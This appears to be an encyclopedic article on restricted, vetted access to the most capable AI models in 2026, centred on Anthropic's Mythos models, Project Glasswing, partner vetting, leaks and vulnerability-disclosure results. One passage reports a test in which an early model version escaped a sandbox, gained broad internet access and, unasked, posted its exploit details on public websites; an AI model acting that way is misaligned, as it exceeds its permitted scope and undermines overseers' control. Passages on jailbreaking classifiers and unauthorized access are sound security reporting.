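# Restricted access to the most capable AI models before general release

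## What it means to restrict access to an AI model

Under restricted access, the developer or a government decides which customers may use an AI model or one version of it. Under a general release, any paying customer or member of the public can use the model. In 2026 the leading AI companies began limiting their most capable models, or the versions with the fewest safeguards, to customers they had vetted. They worried mainly about computer security, because the models had become good at finding and attacking software flaws, a skill that helps defenders as much as attackers. They also worried about biology. The two most relevant companies are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models.

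### How customers reach a model

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are produced by training. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models to themselves and sell access to the models. A customer sends text (the prompt) to a server, which runs the model and sends back the output, so the customer never holds a copy of the weights.

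Users can reach that server in several ways. Most people type into an app or a website. Programmers use an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Their software usually sends an API key, a secret string that ties each request to a customer's account. Large firms often buy access through a cloud company instead. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page for security customers, lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services alongside Anthropic's own apps and API.

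Every request on these routes passes through systems where the developer can set rules, so the developer can refuse the request, log it, or close the user's account. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. It divides the necessary controls into use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or copying the system to get around the use controls. For example, a user who can retrain a model can train it to stop refusing requests.

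Developers can apply use controls outside the model as well as inside it. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that does not want its model to make medical diagnoses. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, but this is crude and would also deprive the model of much harmless knowledge. Or it could vet its users and turn away those who want to diagnose patients. The restrictions of 2026 rely heavily on this kind of vetting.

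Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. One safeguard, the misuse classifier, is a separate automated system that checks prompts and outputs and blocks or flags the harmful ones. Classifiers sometimes stop harmless requests, which are called false positives, and users can get harmful requests through with tricks called jailbreaks.

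### Some terms from computer security

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should prevent. An exploit is code or a method that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day vulnerability is one still unknown to anyone who could fix it, so the maker has had zero days to prepare a patch, or repair. The glossary entry *Zero-Day Attack* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the attack as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability.

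Defenders also write exploits. In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find out whether a flaw is serious, and an organisation's red team does this kind of work as its job. The work is dual-use, meaning that it can help both defenders and attackers, and a tester's request may have exactly the same wording as a criminal's. A classifier that sees only the text cannot always tell them apart, and when it can't, the developer has to know something about the person making the request.

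### Unreleased models, lifted safeguards and early launches

News coverage of "restricted" models runs together three situations that differ in who is missing out and on what.

In one form of restricted access, no customer has the model at all. The developer may be using it internally or still testing it. Some outsiders may have used it too, because companies let independent evaluators look for dangerous capabilities before a launch. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access into black-box (they send prompts and read outputs), grey-box (they also see some of the model's internal numbers) and white-box (they see everything and can retrain the model). The paper found that evaluators mostly get black-box access, and for days rather than weeks.

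In another form of restricted access, the public already has the model, and certain users get it with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic does this with its "Mythos-class" models, the company's name for its most capable tier. Vetted users get the Mythos versions, and everyone else gets the Fable versions, which have stronger safeguards. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it described them as one underlying model. In Fable 5, classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (training a rival model on this one's outputs). When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the same rerouting.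 Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards in Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. A planned programme for biologists would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

The arrangement continued in later versions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for the version current in late November 2026, gives scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific research by AI agents, and attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. For most work, then, vetted customers have no better model than the public does. Because the difference lies in the classifiers, a reliable jailbreak would give an attacker much of what vetting is supposed to withhold. Anthropic reported that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on nearly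 any request, but that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first look. The company said it aimed to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch, since it thought preventing them all was probably impossible.

The remaining case is a launch that reaches some customers first. A staged release opens a model to successively larger groups, and the checks between stages make it a safety measure. Companies also stagger launches for reasons unrelated to misuse. For example, Anthropic gave some firms early access to Fable 5 to try it out, and it intended to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks until it had enough computing capacity to restore it.

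Real cases can combine these kinds of restriction. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, had no public equivalent at the time. Anthropic said it hoped to offer such capabilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. Two months later, it released a newer model to the public with the classifiers attached.

### What a developer can set

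A trusted access programme is a standing scheme in which people or organisations must prove who they are and what they do before they can use restricted capabilities. Anthropic's programme for security work has several tiers, and its conditions cover most of what a developer can control.

The first step in restricting access is deciding whom to admit. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and organisations for a business registration number, and asks both to describe their security work. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give cyber defenders an advantage in access to AI, suggests that for powerful models, providers also check an applicant's own security practices and named members of staff. A well-intentioned applicant with poor security is still a risk, because anyone who breaks into its account gains access to the model.

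A developer can also restrict what approved users do with the model. Anthropic forbids all of them from some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. By default, it also limits the programme to work on the customer's own systems, and a firm that wants to do security work for clients must apply again.

Account and device security matters because the developer has vetted a person or a company, but the server can check only a login. Approval is therefore tied to one account. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. It also requires customers to replace API keys at least every seven days, so that a stolen key soon stops working. For its more sensitive tiers, it requires phishing-resistant MFA, which uses a second factor, such as a hardware key, that a user cannot give to a fake website by mistake.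 *Asymmetry by Design* raises the possibility of allowing the riskiest models only on secured terminals inside controlled buildings.

Customers object most readily to logging. A developer that stores prompts and outputs can look for misuse spread over many innocent-looking requests. But a defender's prompts may describe the weaknesses in its network that it most wants to keep secret. Many business customers prefer zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after processing them. *Asymmetry by Design* notes that rival developers have a commercial reason to compete by monitoring less.

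Finally, a developer can withdraw access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end a customer's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### Why it matters who holds the weights

OpenAI restricted access to a language model as early as February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, which wrote coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest of its four sizes, with 124 million weights. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, and wanted time to study each size before publishing the next. Four outside research groups examined the model under agreements with OpenAI. The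 company's staff also monitored online forums and found some talk of misuse but very little action. This is weak evidence that the staged release worked, because the forums would not have shown what governments were doing, as the team admitted, and a model of GPT-2's modest ability might have done little harm anyway. During the staged release, students at two universities rebuilt the model, and one group published its version.

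Each stage of the GPT-2 release put files on the internet permanently, so Shevlane did not count it as structured access. His early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI served from 2020 to approved users through an API. He argued more generally that people who know enough about a dual-use tool to use it for good also know enough to use it for harm. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because they were concerned about what it might write, but determined users could find a substitute online.

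On 24 February 2023, Meta announced in *Introducing LLaMA* that it would give researchers access to a family of language models case by case, under a noncommercial licence, to "prevent misuse". Approved researchers downloaded the weights. Soon afterwards someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution judged the outcome worse than either openness or secrecy, with the model "relatively closed to the public at large, but accessible to every malicious actor". That June, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta to ask, among other things, whether it had considered an API instead.

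Meta had vetted LLaMA's users much as a trusted access programme does, but it had no way to revoke their access if it changed its mind. Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer within days of their launch, after the US government ordered limits on foreign users. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the episode from the perspective of the allies who lost access. Hosting a model protects it only while its weights remain private, however. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

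### A proposal for tiers, and the dispute over restriction

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes replacing such case-by-case decisions with a public system of three tiers. The open tier would offer deliberately limited models for learning, the research and development tier would check users more strictly as capability rises, and the frontier tier would be restricted to vetted organisations. Each model would be scored from 1 to 3 on four scales (its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its declared use and demonstrated safety). The highest score would determine its tier, so a harmless declared purpose could not offset a dangerous capability. An independent body would assign the tiers, using the capability thresholds that companies already set for themselves. OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness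 Framework, includes such thresholds, the highest of which is called Critical.

The scheme is only a proposal, and it is hard to apply to the Fable models. Fable 5's capabilities alone would put it in the frontier tier, which would close it to the public. Its classifiers could change that only if the scheme rated the model together with its safeguards, and Toh and Jain's highest-score rule leaves little room for that.

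The case for restriction is that a developer which keeps the weights can still monitor use, correct the model and revoke access. By contrast, other researchers stripped the safety training from one of Meta's later open models for under $200 of computing. Restriction can also give defenders a head start. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), this requires the chosen defenders to have their protection in place before attackers find an equivalent model elsewhere and before the public release.

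The case against restriction starts from the same model of delay. Withholding an AI model slows only people who have no other way to get the capability, and Commey shows that if well-funded attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, restriction leaves the attackers ahead. Restriction also concentrates power in the developer and its government, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a country which builds its defences on a foreign model can lose access without notice. Commey does not conclude that release is better, because casual criminals have few substitutes and would gain almost the whole capability on the day of release.

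## Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model up to then, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it would give about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could look for flaws in their own software and in widely used open-source code.

### What the model could do

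Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it had used the model for a few weeks and found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave three examples that the developers had already patched. A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another had survived for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model linked several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

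Outsiders could not check most of the thousands of flaws, because Anthropic withheld the details of those that were still unpatched. For many of these it published cryptographic hashes, so that once the details are released, anyone can confirm that Anthropic had them in April. But in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) traced the OpenBSD flaw through OpenBSD's own records. He found that the fix dated from 25 March and confirmed that the code around it was about 27 years old.

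Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, provides a more controlled comparison. One test, CyberGym, gives a model a rough description of a known flaw in real open-source software and asks it to reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks at the first attempt, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model. On another test, Cybench, it succeeded in every attempt at the 35 challenges that Anthropic ran, so the test is now too easy to be informative.

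The gap was much wider when the models had to write exploits. Anthropic gave each model crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, which Mozilla had since fixed, and asked it to turn them into working attacks on the browser's JavaScript engine. According to the company's technical post, which Willison quotes, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway in 29 more attempts.

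Nearly all of those successes relied on the same two bugs, and Anthropic had left out the browser's sandbox, which stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. A real attacker would also have had to get past the sandbox. When Anthropic removed the two bugs and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. In all, it exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and only unreliably. The technical post also describes a separate case in which Mythos Preview combined four flaws to break out of a browser's sandboxes.

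Outside testers tried an early version of the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with realistic weaknesses. It was the first model to complete an attack on a simulated company network, which the testers estimated would take an expert more than 10 hours. They concluded that it could attack a small, poorly defended company network from start to finish by itself. But the ranges had no active defenders, the model failed on a range that imitated industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The testers treated their results as a minimum because the model kept improving as they let it produce more text. In May, Anthropic reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos Preview to be the first model to solve both of its ranges.

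### Why Anthropic withheld it

Anthropic said it restricted access because the skills that made the model useful to defenders would also speed up attackers if anyone could use it. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's dangerous outputs, and it planned to try new ones first on an upcoming, less capable Opus model. In June it predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. On this reasoning, Glasswing could only give the owners of important software time to repair it.

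The system card states that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview. Under that policy, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone, though with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic therefore based the restriction on its own judgement about cyberattacks, and it published no threshold that outsiders could use to work out when the restriction would end.

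Anthropic also spent 24 hours checking whether an early version might damage internal systems before letting staff use it widely on 24 February, something it had never done before. A later test showed why this was sensible. A researcher had an early version try to escape from a sandbox and send a message to prove it. The model did so, gaining broad internet access on the way, and then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites. Anthropic said it saw severe incidents like this only in versions that predated some of its most effective training.

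Willison thought the caution was justified, though a sceptic could suspect commercial motives. He acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to build excitement about it, and a draft of the announcement that leaked in March described the model as expensive to run. He was persuaded partly by what open-source maintainers were saying. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said that AI-written bug reports used to be obvious rubbish, but that real findings had begun to arrive about a month earlier. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Since hardly anyone had Mythos Preview, most of them presumably came from models already on sale. The reports are good evidence that AI had become dangerous in this field, but the exploit results are better evidence that this particular model needed special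 treatment.

### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners. They were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. The US National Security Agency was using it by late April, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*.

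Anthropic chose the partners, mostly without taking applications, and the cloud firms that delivered the model also restricted access. AWS told customers in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that access was limited to an approved list and that its staff would contact the organisations on it. AWS said that it and Anthropic were giving priority to companies critical to the internet and to open-source maintainers whose software affects hundreds of millions of users. It served the model from only one region, in northern Virginia. Google's cloud business offered the model to "a select group" of customers (Gerstenhaber, *Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026), and Microsoft gave priority to defensive security work in its Azure AI Foundry listing, *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)* (2026). Partners could also use Anthropic's own API. Open-source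 maintainers were the exception and could request access through an existing scheme called Claude for Open Source.

The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work, although the model was also good at many other tasks. Anthropic expected them to search their code for flaws, test compiled programs without seeing the source code, secure laptops and other devices, and run penetration tests. It promised up to $100 million in free usage. After that, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. A token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. These prices were high compared with the $8 and $40 that Anthropic was charging vetted customers for the much newer Mythos 5.2 by late November. The company also donated $2.5 million to two open-source security efforts through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software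 Foundation.

Anthropic monitored partners' use of the model with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and sorted suspicious use into three groups. The most serious was work with almost no innocent purpose, such as building a computer worm, a program that spreads itself between machines. The second was high-risk dual-use work, such as writing exploits, and the third was common tasks, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic planned to block the first group and much of the second in future public models, but it blocked none of the three for Glasswing because defenders needed to do this work. The choice of partners and the security of their accounts therefore mattered far more than they would for a model that blocked such use.

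### The rules on sharing findings

Giving 50 organisations early access helps everyone else only if the findings are shared. At the launch, Anthropic said partners would share information with each other as far as they were able, and it promised a public report within 90 days. But Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had made users sign confidentiality agreements that prevented them from sharing findings.

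Anthropic gave Reuters a somewhat different account. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reported a spokesperson as saying that Glasswing had never had a specific non-disclosure agreement, but that partners had asked for confidentiality and Anthropic had written it into their contracts. Partners wanted assurances before they shared sensitive findings, and they feared that attackers would target them if their membership became known. Both concerns were reasonable, and a list of members would also show attackers where they could try to steal access to Mythos Preview.

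In mid-May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally reveal their membership and share findings, methods, tools and code as they saw fit, including with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. They still had to follow the norms of responsible disclosure, under which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and allows time for a repair. Anthropic's own policy normally allows 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. Partners could therefore share lessons about method at once, but still had to allow time for repairs before publishing details of the flaws.

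### The expansion in June

In late April, within weeks of the launch, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand the project to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). About 70 of those companies would be new, according to The Decoder. Officials had security concerns, and some, including the president's AI adviser David Sacks, also believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing new members with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

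On 2 June, after what Anthropic described as several weeks of close work with partners, the security industry, maintainers and the US government, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations based in more than 15 countries. This was a larger group than the one the White House had reportedly resisted. Many came from industries that the first group had barely covered, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Others were suppliers whose code many organisations and governments use. Anthropic chose them by how much damage a successful attack on their code could do, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The announcement did not name them, but some named themselves. Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the telecoms company was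 the first UK firm to join publicly.

Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic did not list those requirements when it announced the expansion and does not appear to have published them since. It also did not say whether it inspected applicants' systems or relied on their answers, whether it turned anyone away, or whether the rules covered a member's contractors. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which does publish its account rules, such as the weekly replacement of API keys. Outsiders still cannot tell from those rules what a water company had to prove in June. They can judge whom Anthropic meant to admit but have little basis for judging how well those organisations could protect the model.

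### How well secrecy and access held

News of the model leaked through Anthropic's website 12 days before the announcement. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that a draft blog post about Claude Mythos was in a publicly searchable data store. Anthropic's blog software made uploaded files public by default. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, counted close to 3,000 unpublished files in the store, including details of a private retreat for European chief executives. After Fortune contacted Anthropic, the company closed the store and blamed "human error".

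The leak exposed draft text but no part of the model. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the files were early drafts and did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. Still, anyone who read the draft learned that Anthropic considered its new model far ahead of all others in cyber capabilities, which is useful to an attacker choosing a target. The draft also shows that the company had decided by late March to give defenders a head start, before the public knew there was a model to withhold.

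On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen. SiliconANGLE (2026) added that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, and that the person said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no indication the activity had gone beyond that environment.

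The story is well supported, though Anthropic did not confirm it in its replies. If it is right, outsiders got past the restriction on its first day and kept their access for two weeks. The group's apparent lack of interest in hacking limited the harm. It may also explain why monitoring did not expose them sooner, since Anthropic designed its probes to detect cyber misuse and these users apparently did little of it. The weak point was a supplier, and carefully vetting 50 partners does not help much if outsiders can get in through a contractor's systems.

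### The complaint about hand-picked access

Banks and their regulators outside the United States objected most publicly. Banks run a lot of old software, and experts thought that models like Mythos would be good at breaking it. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, and a source told Reuters that Bank of America had also been in the project from the start. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Bank of New York Mellon confirmed that they had since got access, according to S&P Global. European banks were still waiting. On 21 April Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have the model, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse (Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain, *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*, 2026). The central bank later urged the EU to demand access, according to The Next Web. It argued that European banks could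 not otherwise test their systems against an attacker who had the model.

Anthropic missed its own dates for giving European banks access to Mythos. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe said on 16 April that British financial institutions would have the model within a week. Azhar and colleagues' sources expected European banks to get it within days or weeks, after checks that the rollout was secure. S&P Global found that eurozone banks still had no access on 8 May. In mid-July, Seers's *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* reported that only a very small number of banks in Britain had access, mainly the British arms of American banks, and that big British lenders had no date for it. Harriet Rees, whom the UK finance ministry had appointed to promote AI in banking,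 concluded that Britain needed its own models.

Regulators had trouble even getting information. When the European Parliament discussed the model on 6 May, Anthropic did not attend, citing the "short notice" of its invitation. The Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak called this "extremely worrying", according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*. Later that month, Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities (Payment Expert, *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out*, 2026). A briefing can help banks learn what kinds of attack to expect, but they would need access to the model to search their own code with it.

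Less is on record from small firms. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026) quoted one security professional who said that hoarding findings among "an elite tier of tech firms" had created an untenable imbalance, but this complaint was more about secrecy than about who had the model. Open-source maintainers could apply for access, and Anthropic was also scanning more than 1,000 of their projects itself. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Help with fixing bugs may be more useful to an unpaid maintainer than access to a model that finds more of them.

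Anthropic's main answer to the charge of favouritism was that its partners' repairs protect everyone who uses their software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its progress report of 22 May, argued that fixing this shared code reduces the risk for billions of people. It added that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for a public release, and that other organisations could meanwhile find many flaws with models already on sale. This answer suits a small firm that runs mostly standard products, since the firm gets the patches without having to search for the flaws. It is a poor answer for a European bank with decades of its own code, because no Glasswing partner will ever inspect that code and the public models the bank is told to use are weaker than what its American competitors have.

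The company also accepted much of the complaint. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, the company said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At the launch it had suggested that such work might eventually belong with an independent body that included members from business and government.

By the summer, Anthropic was no longer deciding alone who got access. The White House had resisted the wider rollout in April, and in June a US government order led the company to temporarily withdraw the successor model, Mythos 5. In July, a spokesperson who was asked about the British banks told Reuters that Anthropic had begun to give Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States and was coordinating with the US government to reach more. That week, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey appealed to the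 US government for cooperation.

In October, Anthropic opened applications to security teams in general (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Two days later, it began offering free, regular scans to open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) said in the scan announcement that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities, but acknowledged that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

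## What the Glasswing partners did with their head start

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to gain time, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Project Glasswing as a period in which defenders could find and fix flaws before similar models were generally released or reached criminals. Defenders found flaws very quickly but fixed them much more slowly. How long the period lasted depends on what counts as a comparable model.

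### What the partners found

On 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, the top two of four severity grades. Most of the roughly 50 partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet services company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and judged that the model had a lower false-alarm rate than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser.

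Mozilla's figure is especially useful because it can be compared with an earlier one. Earlier in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic put the 271 at more than ten times what Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The comparison was not controlled, so some of the gap may reflect a longer or more expensive search.

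The total of 10,000 is harder to check. Anthropic published no breakdown by partner and did not explain how partners graded severity, though it had a good reason to withhold details of flaws that were still open. Outside evidence does show a surge in recorded flaws. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, counted the flaws that 21 notable organisations had recorded in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Entries of high or critical severity were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Those counts include flaws that people found with other tools.

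### How many were real and serious

Anthropic published much more about its own scans of open-source software. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The next step is triage, in which a person reproduces the flaw, decides whether it is real and grades it again. Six outside security firms did most of this work. Of the 1,752 high or critical reports that had gone through triage, 1,587 (90.6%) described real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) kept their high or critical grade. At that rate, Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 to keep theirs.

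Maintainers rated the flaws lower still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings nearly five months into the project. He found that, of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Only some maintainers publish ratings, so the sample may not be typical. But if the partners relied on the model's own ratings, their total of 10,000 should probably be reduced by a similar proportion.

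Garrity also doubted that more than 90% of the reports were real, since the ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. That objection is weaker, because a withdrawal need not mean a false alarm. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company also withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known or when it edits the details. However, according to the same page, the rate of real flaws includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix, so a finding can count as confirmed without leading to a repair.

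### Why repairs fell behind

By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 high or critical flaws, and they had patched 75. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 flaws of all severities reported to 281 projects by that date, with 97 patched. When Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard on 2 November, the totals were 5,087 reported to 680 projects and 629 patched. The share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%. The number of possible flaws had grown to 37,966, partly because the count includes flaws found by other Claude models. About 33,000 of these had not reached a maintainer, up from about 21,000 in May.

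Much of the delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw, because someone first has to reproduce it, check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report. In June, Garrity calculated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through the candidates at its early pace. The pace did not pick up. Between 22 May and 2 November the total rose by about 21 reports a day, compared with about 27 a day at first, though Anthropic also removed some duplicates from the count. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone straight to maintainers without an outside check. Some maintainers ask for unchecked reports, but they then have to do the checking themselves.

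Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports. A high or critical flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. In May, Anthropic gave two further reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still well within the 90 days that its policy allows for a repair, and it was probably missing some fixes that maintainers hadn't announced. The first reason explains less of the November figures, because the 90 days had by then passed for flaws reported by May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, they would cover only 39% of them.

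Companies can fix flaws much faster in code they own. Mozilla had fixed its 271 flaws by the time Anthropic reported them. Business customers of the scanning product Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general release. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to these customers repairing their own software. Anthropic said that by June many partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. The head start therefore helped organisations with paid engineers most, and in August Anthropic offered $35 million in credits to groups that help open-source projects catch up.

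Someone else can also find a flaw while it sits in a queue. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and the security startup AISLE found and fixed one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic's report arrived. These discoveries were harmless, but an attacker could search the same code and would not report what they found.

A patch protects only the people who install it. Organisations usually test updates first, because a bad one can break a working system, and some devices go without updates for years. In a summary of its June research, Anthropic said that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. A patch can also help attackers, who can study the change to work out what was wrong. Glasswing also increased the number of patches to test and install.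 One release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many as usual. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases the fix, so its count does not show how many users were protected.

### How long the lead lasted

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best evidence on this, because it ran the same test on one model after another. The test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

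By that measure, the lead lasted about three weeks. On 30 April AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Willison (2026) pointed out that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

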